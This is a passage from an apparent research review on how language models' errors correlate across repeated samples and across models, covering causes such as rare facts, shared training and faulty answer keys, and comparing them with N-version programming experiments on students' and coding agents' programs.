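Differences between questions accounted for about 91% of the variance in a typical model's errors. This share is the intraclass correlation, ρ, applied to the size of errors instead of to right and wrong answers. Thirty answers from one model gave about as much information as 1.1 independent answers. Averaging the thirty reduced the error by a median of 1.7%, whereas it would have reduced it by at least 74% if the answers to each question had scattered around the true value.

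As the theory of repeated sampling predicts, the random parts of two answers to the same question in the same run of the experiment were almost uncorrelated, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.03 for every model. Pooling the runs raised the correlation to as much as 0.65 for one model, because some runs used a different prompt and answers to the same prompt tended to err in the same direction. Samples are therefore independent only if we hold both the question and the prompt fixed.

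Different models also went wrong on the same questions. Fortuna and Bertalanič averaged each model's errors on each question, then correlated these averages between pairs of models. The mean correlation was 0.83, but a few extreme quantities inflate this figure. The true answers ranged from 10⁻²⁹ to 10⁹⁰, and all the models' estimates were skewed towards about a million, so they all made enormous errors on the largest and smallest quantities. Methods that limit the influence of such questions gave correlations of 0.64 to 0.67.

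For single answers from two different models, the correlation was 0.59. This is about what we would expect from the other results, because random variation in each answer weakens the link between the models:

0.65 × 0.91 ≈ 0.59

Thirty answers whose errors all had this correlation would be worth about 1.7 independent answers, compared with 1.1 from repeating one model. Models from the same family weren't noticeably more alike than other models, whereas on Kim and colleagues' leaderboards they were. However, with only 15 models, there were few related pairs to compare.

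The tendency to pull estimates towards a million explained only about 17% of the question-level variation, and removing it left the correlation between models at 0.60 to 0.69. Errors in the answer key don't seem to be the main cause either. An audit found possible mistakes in 5.5% of the questions, and dropping those changed the average shared error per question by about 5%. Similar training text or ambiguous questions could explain the rest. A second set of 500 questions from Science Olympiad contests produced nearly the same correlation between single answers from different models, 0.56.

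In the same study, groups of model copies discussed their estimates for three rounds. Discussion reduced the spread of answers within a group by 93% but left the question-level error almost unchanged.

### How much questions differ in difficulty

Most of the studies above use multiple-choice tests or tasks that require calculation. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) looked at short factual answers, which are closer to the usual idea of a hallucination. Five open-weight models answered 142 questions at temperature 0. Each question had a complete version and one with its main subject removed. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

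On the complete versions, the five models' error rates ranged only from 34.5% to 41.7% of the questions they attempted, while difficulty varied far more from question to question. Sadi and colleagues fitted a model that gives each question its own difficulty, measured as the logarithm of the odds of a wrong answer (the logit scale). The standard deviation across questions was 2.8, so a question one standard deviation harder than another has about 16 times the odds of error. If the middle question had a 30% error rate, which would roughly reproduce the average of 39%, the rate would be about 2.5% for a question one standard deviation easier and 88% for one that much harder.

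On this scale, differences between questions account for about 70% of the variation in whether an answer is wrong. This is roughly equivalent to a tetrachoric correlation of 0.70 between two answers to the same question, compared with an average of 0.78 between the models Chen tested on MATH-500. Most of Sadi and colleagues' figure reflects difficulty shared across models, because each question could receive up to ten answers, and 40 of the 45 possible pairs of answers come from different models.

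The choice of questions probably widened the spread. The questions came from trivia, school geography, clinical knowledge, law and TruthfulQA, a benchmark that researchers wrote to lead models into repeating common misconceptions. Fourteen questions referred to answer options that the models never saw. A random sample of ordinary users' questions might show less spread.

Before scoring any responses, the team registered its hypotheses, which concerned specialist questions, confidence and the effect of missing information. The spread in difficulty wasn't among them, so preregistration doesn't strengthen that result. Errors rose from 39.1% of attempted answers to 52.0% when the subject was missing, and the models asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of the time. Three quarters of all their wrong answers contained no expression of doubt.

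Both raters had often marked requests for clarification as wrong answers, even though the registered rules called for a separate category. The team found this in an audit and changed 247 labels. It published the original labels alongside the new ones so others can check the effect of the changes.

### Why the overlap can be 60% or 10%

Tan and colleagues' 9.6% overlap in self-consistent errors has a different denominator from the 60% on Helm, and a single set of answers can produce both percentages. The much lower figure therefore doesn't by itself show that language models are more independent than the 60% suggests.

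Suppose models A and B answer the same 1,000 questions. A gets 200 wrong and B gets 120 wrong, including 80 that both get wrong. We then ask both models each question another 15 times to see which errors they repeat in every sample. This table divides A's 200 errors by what B did.

| | A repeats its error every time | A's answer varies | All of A's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| B is right | 60 | 60 | 120 |
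| B gives a different wrong answer | 10 | 22 | 32 |
| B first gives the same wrong answer but doesn't always repeat it | 20 | 16 | 36 |
| B gives the same wrong answer every time | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

Kim and colleagues' method would give 60%, because the models gave the same wrong answer on 48 of the 80 questions that both got wrong. Tan and colleagues' method would give 10%, because A repeats 100 errors every time and B also repeats 10 of those every time.

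Most of the change comes from including questions that B got right. If we count every question that at least one model got wrong, the overlap is 48 out of 240, or 20%. Kim and colleagues' data show a similar drop. For two Helm models of average accuracy from different companies, the 60% falls to 24% when the calculation includes questions that only one of them got wrong. If those two models have equal error rates, then when one is wrong, the other gives the same wrong answer about 34% of the time.

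Other differences could explain the rest of the gap between 34% and 9.6%. Two wrong written answers are less likely to match by chance than two picks from three wrong options, and Tan and colleagues also required the second model to repeat the error consistently. Their second model was five times as large as the first and may have known more of the answers. The published results don't show how much each difference contributes.

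The percentage of shared errors also depends on the direction of the comparison. If B had only 40 self-consistent errors in the example, the 10 it shares with A would be 10% of A's but 25% of B's. Tan and colleagues' 9.6% is for one pair of models in one direction, whereas Kim and colleagues' 60% is an average over 2,485 pairs.

Someone who uses B to check A needs to know how often B repeats A's wrong answers, which is 24% of the time in this example. The two models' first answers agree on 808 questions, and 48 of those answers are wrong. Accepting an answer only when both models agree therefore lowers the error rate from A's 20% to 5.9%. If the models had made their errors independently, and their answers had matched a third of the time when both were wrong, the error rate would have fallen to 1.1%.

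## Tests of why errors fall on the same questions

Fortuna and Bertalanič point out that a correlation between two models' errors doesn't identify its cause. Models that learned from similar text would tend to fail on the same questions, but so would unrelated models if the questions were confusing or the answer key was wrong. These possible causes predict different patterns of errors. An experiment that changes only the suspected cause gives stronger evidence than a comparison of questions or models that already differ in many ways.

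| Possible cause | What we would expect to see | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Facts too rare to learn | Shared failures with scattered answers | Mathematical proof |
| Tasks unsuited to a type of model | Shared failures among models of that type | Proof for a simple model, comparison of two newer ones |
| Common misconceptions | Identical wrong answers | Comparisons of questions and models |
| Similar training | Matching answers even where there is no fact to know | Comparisons of existing models |
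| Answer format | Shared failures that disappear when models can guess | Experiment |
| Faulty answer keys | Identical "wrong" answers that are actually right | Audits and rescoring |

### Facts too rare to learn

Kalai and colleagues prove a lower limit on the error rate of a base model, which has been trained to imitate text but not yet to act as a chatbot. They consider facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays, where knowing one person's doesn't help in working out another's.

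The argument uses an estimator that Alan Turing devised. Suppose a body of text mentions birthdays a billion times, and 20% of those mentions concern people whose birthday comes up only once. If we read one more mention from the same kind of text, the chance that it concerns somebody new is also about 20%. A model trained on the first text has no information about these people. If it states birthdays for them as often as ordinary text does, it has to guess, and each guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Its error rate on birthdays will be about 20%, even if every date in its training text was correct and it remembers them all.

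The theorem makes this precise. With at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them that state a fact found nowhere else in the training text, and w is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question (364 for birthdays). In the example, the second and third terms are each about half a percentage point, so the limit is 18.9% minus δ. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a training procedure with a δ of zero can keep the error rate to about 20%, so the limit is nearly exact in this setting.

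The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model gives its relatively likely answers (those with a probability above 1/w) and how often ordinary text gives them. A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors but would have a large δ. The usual training objective pushes δ towards zero, because when δ is larger, scaling those probabilities up or down would improve the model's training score.

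Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average. They argue that developers who train models to do well on such tests end up rewarding guesses.

If the argument is right, errors should be extremely clustered. For a model that always answers 80% of our birthday questions correctly and guesses on the rest, θ is 0 on the first group and 364/365 on the second, which gives a ρ of 0.997. The wrong answers should be scattered, however, because a calibrated model with no information about a person's birthday would spread its guesses evenly over the year, and two such guesses match only once in 365 times. A second model trained on similar text would probably lack the same facts, so it would fail on the same questions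 but give different answers.

In May 2025, for example, Kalai and colleagues asked GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. The models gave three different titles with three different years, all wrong. Chatbots won't necessarily give varied wrong answers like these, though, because later training can make a model less calibrated. It may then settle on one guess and repeat it.

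We can't use the theorem to work out how much of the clustering on real benchmarks comes from rare facts. Chauhan's questions about obscure subjects most often drew varied answers with low token probabilities, which fits the prediction, but obscure subjects may differ from famous ones in other ways. A direct test would be to train otherwise identical models on text that mentions a fact more or less often.

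### Tasks unsuited to a type of model

DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in DEEPSEEK even though the word was in the question, so missing facts can't explain the error. Kalai and colleagues attribute it to the way the model handles the task. The model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K instead of individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons at length before answering, spells the word out letter by letter and counts reliably. If the two models learned from similar text, as Kalai and colleagues assume, the difference must lie in how they work. However, the comparison is between two finished models, which may differ in other ways.

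For a much simpler kind of model, Kalai and colleagues prove that the design causes the errors. A trigram model, common in the 1980s and 1990s, chooses each word by looking only at the two words before it. Suppose it must choose between "her mind" and "his mind" to complete two sentences, "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of". Both end in "out of", so the model must give "her mind" the same probability in each. If that probability is 70%, the model is wrong 30% of the time on the "She" sentence and 70% of the time on the "He" sentence. The two error rates always add up to 100%, whatever text the model learned from. Models of one type can therefore share errors without sharing any training data.

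Nearly all current language models use the transformer architecture, which might account for some of their shared errors. Goel and colleagues' results for Mamba, which uses a different architecture, suggest that the shared architecture isn't the whole explanation.

### Common misconceptions

A model that imitates text also imitates the mistakes in it. Suppose 70% of the passages that answer a question give the same false answer and the other 30% give the true one. A model that reproduces these proportions at temperature 1 is wrong 70% of the time. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities before rescaling them, which raises the error rate to 84% if each answer is a single token. At temperature 0, the model always gives the false answer.

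A second model trained on the same text would have the same error rates. The two would give the same false answer 49% of the time at a temperature of 1, 71% at 0.5 and every time at 0. Anyone who checked the answer by asking again, or by asking the other model, would usually get the same answer.

TruthfulQA, published in 2022, tests models on questions likely to produce this kind of error. Kalai and colleagues cite it as evidence that models replicate falsehoods from their training text, although they don't analyze this cause mathematically. They report that training after the base stage has reduced some of these errors, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Results from early models therefore probably overstate the problem in current ones.

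If misconceptions caused most shared failures, we would expect many questions on which nearly every model chose the same wrong option. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* found very few, and nearly all of those had a faulty answer key or more than one correct option. This is weak evidence against misconceptions as a general cause, because MMLU-Pro consists of academic questions, where popular myths should matter less than in everyday conversation. A misconception that misled half the models would also not be counted.

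Neither result isolates the effect of the training text. For example, a question that invites a popular myth may also be confusingly worded. Researchers could separate the effects of training text and wording by planting a falsehood in one model's training text, leaving it out of another's, and asking both models the same question.

### Agreement about things that don't exist

Models can also agree on answers that no text contains. In *Shared Imagination* (2025), Zhou, Xiong and colleagues had 13 models from the GPT, Claude, Mistral and Llama 3 families write multiple-choice questions about invented concepts in 17 academic subjects. One question was which two particles take part in the nonexistent "Peterson interaction". The model that wrote each question also marked one of its four options as correct. All 13 models then answered the questions in new sessions with the options shuffled.

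The model wrote half of the 8,840 questions directly. For the other half, it first invented a paragraph about the concept and then wrote a question based on that paragraph, which the models answering the question never saw. The percentages below leave out questions that a model declined to answer.

| | Question written directly | Question based on an invented paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% | 25% |
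| The researchers, guessing from the wording | 35% | 55% |
| Average of the 13 models | 54% | 86% |

The researchers' own scores, from 170 questions of each kind, show that the wording gives some answers away. In questions based on a paragraph, for example, most of the models that wrote questions made the intended answer the longest of the four more than half the time. Always choosing the longest option would still score well below 86%, so the models must have picked up other cues. They also scored higher when the options stayed in their original order, by up to 10 percentage points when a model answered its own directly written questions.

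A high score therefore means that one model can often pick another model's intended answer from four options, not that the two would independently tell a user the same falsehood. Zhou and colleagues also tried removing the options and having GPT-4o score how close each written answer came to one of them. The scores were well above zero, but that was easy to achieve because an answer that matched any of the wrong options earned 50 points out of 100. This test included only GPT models. The three chatbots that Kalai and colleagues asked about the dissertation had no options to choose from, and each gave a different title.

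Other experiments varied how the models wrote the questions. When a model wrote five in a row, the later ones were easier for other models to answer correctly, and longer questions were easier too. Zhou and colleagues suggest that models converge as they write, but acknowledge that order and length may be linked to many other factors. When asked directly, the models could often tell that an invented paragraph was fictional, but they were much less likely to choose a fifth answer option stating that the concept didn't exist.

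To look for the cause, Zhou and colleagues gave the questions to other models. The base versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B did about as well as the instruction-tuned versions, so the effect doesn't depend on instruction tuning. Most models from before ChatGPT scored at or just above chance. One of them, GPT-NeoX, has 20 billion parameters, more than either of the newer base models, so size doesn't explain the effect either.

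Zhou and colleagues think that overlapping training text is the main cause. Newer models train on around 10 trillion tokens drawn from many of the same websites, books and code, whereas GPT-NeoX trained on about 240 billion. The models are unlikely to be copying directly, because web searches found nothing relevant for more than 90% of the invented concepts. They would instead have to be extrapolating from similar material in similar ways.

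The researchers did not train models on different text to test this. Older models may be bad at multiple-choice questions of any kind, and newer ones may resemble each other because some learned from text that other models wrote. The comparison also does not separate the effect of overlap between models' training text from the effect of the amount of text.

### Models that write alike

If similar training leads to shared errors, models whose ordinary writing is similar should also share more errors on tests. For *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, researchers gave 38 models the same 100 open-ended prompts, collected 50 responses to each prompt from each model, and used a file compressor to measure how much the models' writing differed.

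A compressor saves space by exploiting patterns, so two texts with patterns in common take up less space when compressed together. If C(x) and C(y) are the compressed sizes of two responses and C(xy) is the size of the two joined together, then

distance = [C(xy) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)] / the larger of C(x) and C(y)

Two responses that each compress to 1,000 bytes, and to 1,600 bytes together, are 0.6 apart. Some of this distance depends only on which characters the models use and how often. The researchers therefore shuffled the bytes in every response, measured the distances again, and kept only the part of each original distance that the shuffled distances didn't predict.

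They then compared this measure with how often each pair of models gave the same wrong answer on ten benchmarks. They adjusted the observed matches by subtracting the number expected given the two models' error rates and how often the other 36 models' wrong answers coincided. This test is stricter than a simple count of matches because it accounts for benchmarks on which most models tend to choose the same wrong options.

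Pairs of models that wrote less alike tended to give fewer matching wrong answers. After the researchers adjusted for accuracy and for similarity in meaning, the rank correlation between difference in writing and matching wrong answers averaged −0.22 (95% interval −0.31 to −0.12). It was negative on all ten benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, although the intervals for six of them included zero. Even on GPQA-Diamond, where the correlation was −0.34, difference in writing accounted for only about 12% of the remaining variation in how the pairs ranked on matching wrong answers.

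The result also depends heavily on the adjustments. Before the scrambling step, the compression distance correlated slightly in the opposite direction (+0.10), and the researchers cite this reversal as a reason to prefer the adjusted measure. Because their choice of measure rests partly on the result, it needs confirmation on a new set of models. Similarity in meaning, which is closely related to the adjusted measure, had no clear link with shared errors when the researchers adjusted only for accuracy.

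Even if the correlation holds up, it won't explain why two models write alike. They may have learned from the same text, from each other's output or from similar human feedback. Kim and colleagues' findings about developers and accuracy have the same limitation, because they also come from comparing finished models.

### The same questions with and without options

Answer format is easier to test, because a researcher can change it without training a new model. Chen took multiple-choice questions from GPQA-Diamond, removed the options and had 18 models write their own answers. All 18 gave a gradable answer to 79 of the questions, and all 18 were wrong on 10 of those, or 12.7% (95% interval 6.2% to 22.0%). In multiple-choice form, at least one model answered each of these questions correctly. Chen concludes that the open-ended format, not the subject matter, leads to shared failure.

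Guessing alone could produce this difference. If 18 models guessed independently among four options, they would all be wrong on only about one question in 177. So even if no model knew the answer to any of the ten questions, each question would almost certainly have received at least one right answer in multiple-choice form.

The models' accuracy supports this explanation. Eleven models answered the questions in both forms, and their average accuracy was 51% without options and 66% with them. If they knew 51% of the answers and guessed blindly on the rest, we would expect 63%. The best score rose from 77% to 91%, more than the 83% expected from guessing, so strong models may also use the options to rule out wrong answers or recognise the right one. The experiment shows that format changes the measured all-wrong rate, but the models may have the same gaps in their knowledge in both formats.

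The comparison of all-wrong rates is also uneven, because the multiple-choice results came from 52 models and the written answers from 18. In either format, a larger pool is less likely to be all wrong. Comparing only the 11 models that took both versions would remove this problem, but guessing could still lower the multiple-choice rate, since even 11 models guessing independently would all miss a four-option question only about 4% of the time.

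Grading is another possible explanation. A program can mark a multiple-choice answer, but five language models judged whether each written answer matched the reference. Chen kept judges from grading their own answers and counted ties as wrong. The number of shared failures depends heavily on how many judges have to accept an answer:

| An answer counts as right if | Questions on which all 18 models were wrong |
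|---|---|
| At least one judge accepts it | 3 of 79 (3.8%) |
| A majority of judges accept it | 10 of 79 (12.7%) |
| Every judge accepts it | 19 of 79 (24.1%) |

The judges agreed well with each other, but no human checked their decisions, and they could have made the same mistakes. Under the most lenient rule, the difference between the formats comes from three questions and could be due to chance. Removing the options may also have left some questions with more than one reasonable answer.

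The estimate is probably too low. Some models used up their token limit on reasoning and returned nothing. Chen asked again with higher limits, but only 79 of the 130 questions had gradable answers from all 18 models. On the other 51, the models that did answer were less accurate, so the full set would probably contain more shared failures.

### Faulty answer keys

When an answer key is wrong, models that answer correctly are marked wrong, and they usually give identical answers, so their results look like the most worrying kind of shared error.

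Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and the answer key is wrong on 20 of them. Two models make real errors independently, so their true error correlation is zero. We assume that the faulty key never matches a model's real error. The benchmark results would be as follows for two fairly accurate models and for two very accurate ones.

| | Each model is really wrong on 10% | Each model is really wrong on 2% |
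|---|---|---|
| Questions each model appears to get wrong | 118 | 40 |
| Questions both appear to get wrong | 29.8 | 20.4 |
| Of these, questions both actually got right | 16.2 | 19.2 |
| Apparent error correlation (φ) | 0.15 | 0.49 |

The false correlation is much larger for the more accurate pair because those two models make few real errors to dilute it. Faulty keys could account for part of the link that Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues found between accuracy and shared errors. They would also keep the measured all-wrong rate in this example from falling below about 2%, however many good models joined the ensemble.

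Only 2% of the questions have a faulty answer key, but those questions make up 67% of the apparent joint failures for the first pair and 98% for the second. An audit of frequently failed questions should therefore find far more faults than an audit of a random sample. OpenAI's February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that runs tests on models' software fixes, covered 138 problems that models often failed and found flawed tests in at least 59.4% of them. This percentage applies only to the audited problems, but those are the ones most likely to be counted as shared failures.

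Errors in the answer key had much less effect on Fortuna and Bertalanič's estimation questions, where removing the suspect questions changed the shared error by only about 5%. The researchers flagged a question as suspect if the models' estimates were close together (the middle half spanned no more than a factor of ten) but differed from the key by a factor of about 30 or more. They could independently check the true value for four of the 29 flagged questions, and the models were right on all four. Most of the others were badly posed.

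The two audits don't conflict. Fortuna and Bertalanič's models were usually wrong by more than a factor of ten, so real errors far outnumbered faulty answer keys, whereas OpenAI looked only at problems with frequent failures. Fortuna and Bertalanič's rule also misses a wrong key if the models disagree, and it flags a correct key if they all make the same large mistake. Auditors can use agreement among models to decide which questions to check first, but they still need an independent source for the right answer.

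## Experiments with independently written programs

N-version programming, which uses separately written programs, offers an unusually direct test of whether separate sources make different mistakes. Software engineers can run a program on a million inputs and compare every output with that of a trusted reference program, whereas researchers who study factual errors have to look up a correct answer for every question. Each program corresponds to a language model, and each input to a question.

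### The 1986 experiment

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, write a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program reads up to 100 radar points, checks 15 conditions, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. All the students wrote in Pascal from the same specification, and the researchers told them not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each student so that the tests wouldn't remove the same faults from every program.

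The researchers then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs. They counted a failure whenever a program crashed or any of its 241 outputs differed from the reference program's. The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs.

To find how many joint failures independence would produce, let pᵢ be the failure rate of program i. The chance that no program fails on a given input, P₀, is the product of all the (1 − pᵢ), and the chance that exactly one fails is

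P₁ = P₀ × [p₁/(1 − p₁) + p₂/(1 − p₂) + …]

The expected number of inputs on which two or more programs fail is then 1,000,000 × (1 − P₀ − P₁), which Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) puts at 127. Knight and Leveson observed 1,255, about 100 standard deviations more. Three or more programs failed together on 704 inputs, whereas independent failures at the same rates would produce about one such input in two million.

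Programs from one university shared faults with programs from the other, so the teaching at one of them can't explain the overlap. Some students forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle at one of them is 180 degrees, not only when it is 0. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed on every input where the second did.

But programs with the same mistake don't always fail together. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different result when the numbers are rounded. This fault made each of their programs fail between 71 and 206 times, but it made two or more of them fail on the same input only eight times. A vote would have corrected nearly all of these failures.

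### A dispute about faults and failures

Algirdas Avizienis, who helped develop N-version programming, and three of his former students argued that a more rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults. They objected that the programs were small and the acceptance tests too weak. In their own study of six programs, they had removed 82 faults before acceptance and found only one identical pair.

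In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults doesn't show whether programs fail on the same inputs. In their experiment, faults that looked unrelated had also caused programs to fail together. They found no evidence that the critics had tested independence. They also argued that the critics' 64-page specification prescribed so much of the design that the teams had little room to differ.

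Another objection was that Knight and Leveson had counted any two failures on the same input, whereas a vote returns a wrong result only if the failing programs make similar errors. They reported that voting on each of the 241 outputs separately gave identical results. Programs that failed together therefore seem to have got the same outputs wrong, and since each output was either true or false, they would have given the same wrong answer.

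A larger experiment led by NASA provides better evidence on whether the development process caused the shared failures. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (1991) describes tests of 20 programs from four universities on about 920,000 inputs. The programmers used a process similar to the critics', and Knight and Leveson report that the failures again weren't independent. The team included one of the critics, John Kelly, but also Knight, so this wasn't a fully separate confirmation.

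### Whether voting pays without independence

In *N-version Design vs. One Good Version*, Hatton (1997) asked whether money is better spent on several ordinary programs or one excellent one, and concluded in favor of several, especially when failure is costly. Popov and Strigini's *Reliability of Diverse Systems* describes his argument as combining the benefit of voting in Knight and Leveson's data with the fact that, if failures were independent, this benefit would grow as the programs improved. They consider the argument useful as a "what if" projection.

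Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) tested this projection in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*. In Knight and Leveson's data, a single program failed on about 700 inputs in a million on average, and a majority vote of three programs failed on 37. Voting therefore reduced failures by a factor of 19. If the programs had failed independently at the same rates, the factor would have been about 640. Correlation eliminated most of the theoretical improvement, but voting still removed about 95% of the failures.

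One very faulty program accounted for about half of the individual failures, and three-version voting easily corrects a single bad program. When Littlewood and colleagues removed it, the factor fell from 19 to 11. As they removed more of the worst programs to imitate better development, the factor fell to 7 and then rose unevenly to as much as 92. In NASA's data the factor ranged from 2 to 64 across six operating conditions, and it tended to be smaller where the programs were more reliable. Hatton was therefore right that voting can help without independence, but developers can't assume the benefit will grow as the programs improve. Littlewood and colleagues acknowledge that neither experiment was designed to test this.

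Voting also didn't make the programs reliable enough for the most dangerous uses. Knight and Leveson say that US aviation rules in practice allow critical systems no more than one failure in a billion hours of operation. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments can't justify assuming that programs fail independently at such low failure rates.

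### The same specification, given to coding agents

AI coding agents have made it cheap to produce extra versions of a program. Ron and colleagues gave the 1986 specification to five agent systems, which ran 23 models between them, and asked for programs in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 programs requested, 48 passed a 200-input acceptance test. They ran these 48 on one million random inputs, using the same definition of failure as in 1986.

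| | 1986: students | 2026: coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Failures of the worst program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Average failures per program | about 700 | 387 |
| Joint failures expected under independence | 127 | 115 |
| Joint failures observed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Average failures of a three-version vote | 37 | 131 |

The 2026 total is 3.7 times the number expected under independence, but this ratio understates how closely most of the failures overlapped. The worst program failed so often that its failures would coincide with those of other programs on about 85 inputs by chance. Among the other 47 programs, about 30 joint failures would be expected under independence, but there were at least 419.

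Twenty-one programs failed at least once, giving 210 possible pairs. In 121 of these pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. That number of matches is possible only if 16 of the 21 programs all failed on the same set of inputs. In many of the matching pairs, the two programs came from different agent systems or were written in different programming languages.

The main cause was another mistake in geometry. Two of the conditions require the program to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which isn't always the smallest one that contains them. For points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), a radius of 5 is enough, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. With a limit of 8, a program with this fault would wrongly report that the points don't fit. A 200-input acceptance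 test has about a 92% chance of missing a fault that causes 419 failures in a million inputs.

Ron and colleagues tested voting in all 17,296 possible groups of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. Much of the improvement came from outvoting the worst program, which produced 56% of all individual failures. Without it, a single program failed 173 times on average, and voting would have reduced that by only about a fifth to a third. The groups that failed did so about 416 times on average, because at least two of their three programs usually had the circle fault.

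The agents' programs were more reliable than the students' on average, yet their three-version votes failed more often. This comparison is rough because the two experiments generated their random inputs differently, but it fits the finding that many of the agents' programs shared one fault. None of the 11 accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex failed, so a developer who had chosen Codex would have gained nothing from voting. The developer couldn't have learned this from the acceptance test, though, because all 48 programs passed it.

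### A test on 224 problems

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) used 224 programming contest problems instead of a single specification. Twelve models wrote solutions in five languages (Python, C++, Java, C and Rust) under three kinds of prompt: a plain request for a solution, one encouraging step-by-step reasoning, and one requesting something unconventional. The researchers requested five solutions for each combination of model, language and prompt, or 900 per problem, and discarded the 41% that failed basic tests. They ran the rest on ten ordinary inputs per problem and about 20 edge cases, such as the largest input allowed.

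If one program fails F₁ of T tests and another fails F₂, the number of tests both fail should be about F₁F₂/T by chance. For example, if one program fails six of 30 tests and another fails five, they should share one failure. On ordinary inputs, an average of 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected by chance, and on edge cases 72% did. The formula treats all tests as equally hard, so some of the overlap reflects differences in difficulty, which are the source of correlation in Eckhardt and Lee's model.

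Nogueira and colleagues then calculated how much of the benefit of independence majority voting achieved:

effectiveness = (reliability of the vote − average reliability of the programs in it) / (reliability expected under independence − average reliability of the programs in it)

A program or vote counts as reliable on a problem only if it passes every test. An effectiveness of 1 means voting achieved the full gain expected if programs failed independently, and 0 means it achieved none of it.

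| Programs in the vote | Three versions | Five versions |
|---|---|---|
| All combinations | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| All from one model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| From different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| All in one language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| In different languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| All from one prompting strategy | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| From different prompting strategies | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Mixing models helped much more than mixing languages, and changing the prompt made little difference. The choice of models also mattered. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose failures overlapped least, reached 0.69 with five versions. With one pair of weaker models, voting did worse than the average single program.

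Average reliability rose only from 0.88 for single programs to 0.91 when five versions voted. These levels are hard to reconcile with the paper's finding that only about 68% of the programs that passed the basic tests went on to pass every test, so the comparisons between kinds of ensemble are more informative than the levels. No combination beat the best single model, GPT-OSS, which scored 0.98 alone and 0.97 when combined with GPT-4.1-mini. The study didn't include the largest models of its time, and it excluded problems that nearly all earlier programs had solved or failed, so it can't show how often every model fails together, which Chen's programming test measured.

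The researchers also read roughly 650 faulty programs. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying fault. They used overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, and ignored how the values were arranged. Nogueira and colleagues call this an illusion of diversity. However, voting among programs that share a mistake can still give the right answer if the mistake makes them fail on different inputs, as the students' cosine error did.

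### From programs to factual questions

A program applies the same rule to every input, so one misunderstanding about circles caused hundreds of joint failures. Those failures are better evidence about that one fault than about how often programmers share faults in general. A language model that gets one person's birthday wrong may still get everyone else's right, so a hundred shared errors about birthdays are closer to a hundred separate pieces of evidence. For the same reason, the 224 contest problems are a better guide to how often models share mistakes than a million inputs to one program.

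A program normally gives the same output each time it runs on the same input, so its error rate on that input is either 0 or 1. Running it again is like asking a model the same question again at temperature 0. Asking one model to write several programs is closer to repeated sampling. The low effectiveness of votes among those programs (0.24 to 0.27) agrees with the evidence that repeated answers from one model share many errors.

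The tenfold excess of joint failures found in 1986 can't occur with models that are often wrong. Two models that each get 20% of questions wrong can fail together at most five times as often as they would if their errors were independent. The software studies also count a vote as wrong whenever most of the programs fail, even if their outputs differ. This rule suits yes-or-no questions, but it overstates how often voting fails on open questions where the wrong answers differ from one another.

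Developers can also test a program before they use it. Acceptance tests remove faults that cause frequent failures, so the faults left in the programs from the 1986 and 2026 experiments were mostly rare ones. A user who asks a language model for one fact has no equivalent tests.

Ron and colleagues found that their specification was ambiguous about which of two methods to use for measuring certain angles. The methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give different results in borderline cases after rounding. Some programs used one method and the reference program used the other, so the researchers counted the differences as failures. Similarly, if several models interpret a factual question in a reasonable way that its author didn't intend, a benchmark will record a shared error.

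Knight and Leveson thought that ambiguity in the specification had caused none of the shared faults in their experiment. But all their students worked from the same specification, as did all the coding agents tested in 2026. Shape of Code notes that people often suggest the shared specification as a cause of common mistakes, but its author knows of no published study of this. With factual questions, researchers could easily test whether shared wording contributes to shared failures by asking each question in several wordings and checking whether the same models still fail together.

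## Experiments with votes, judge panels and mixed ensembles

In the software experiments, voting removed many failures even though the programs made overlapping mistakes. Language models are wrong far more often than those programs, and one member of a panel is often clearly better than the rest. A vote is only worth using if it beats the best member, not just the average one.

### Nine judges worth about two votes

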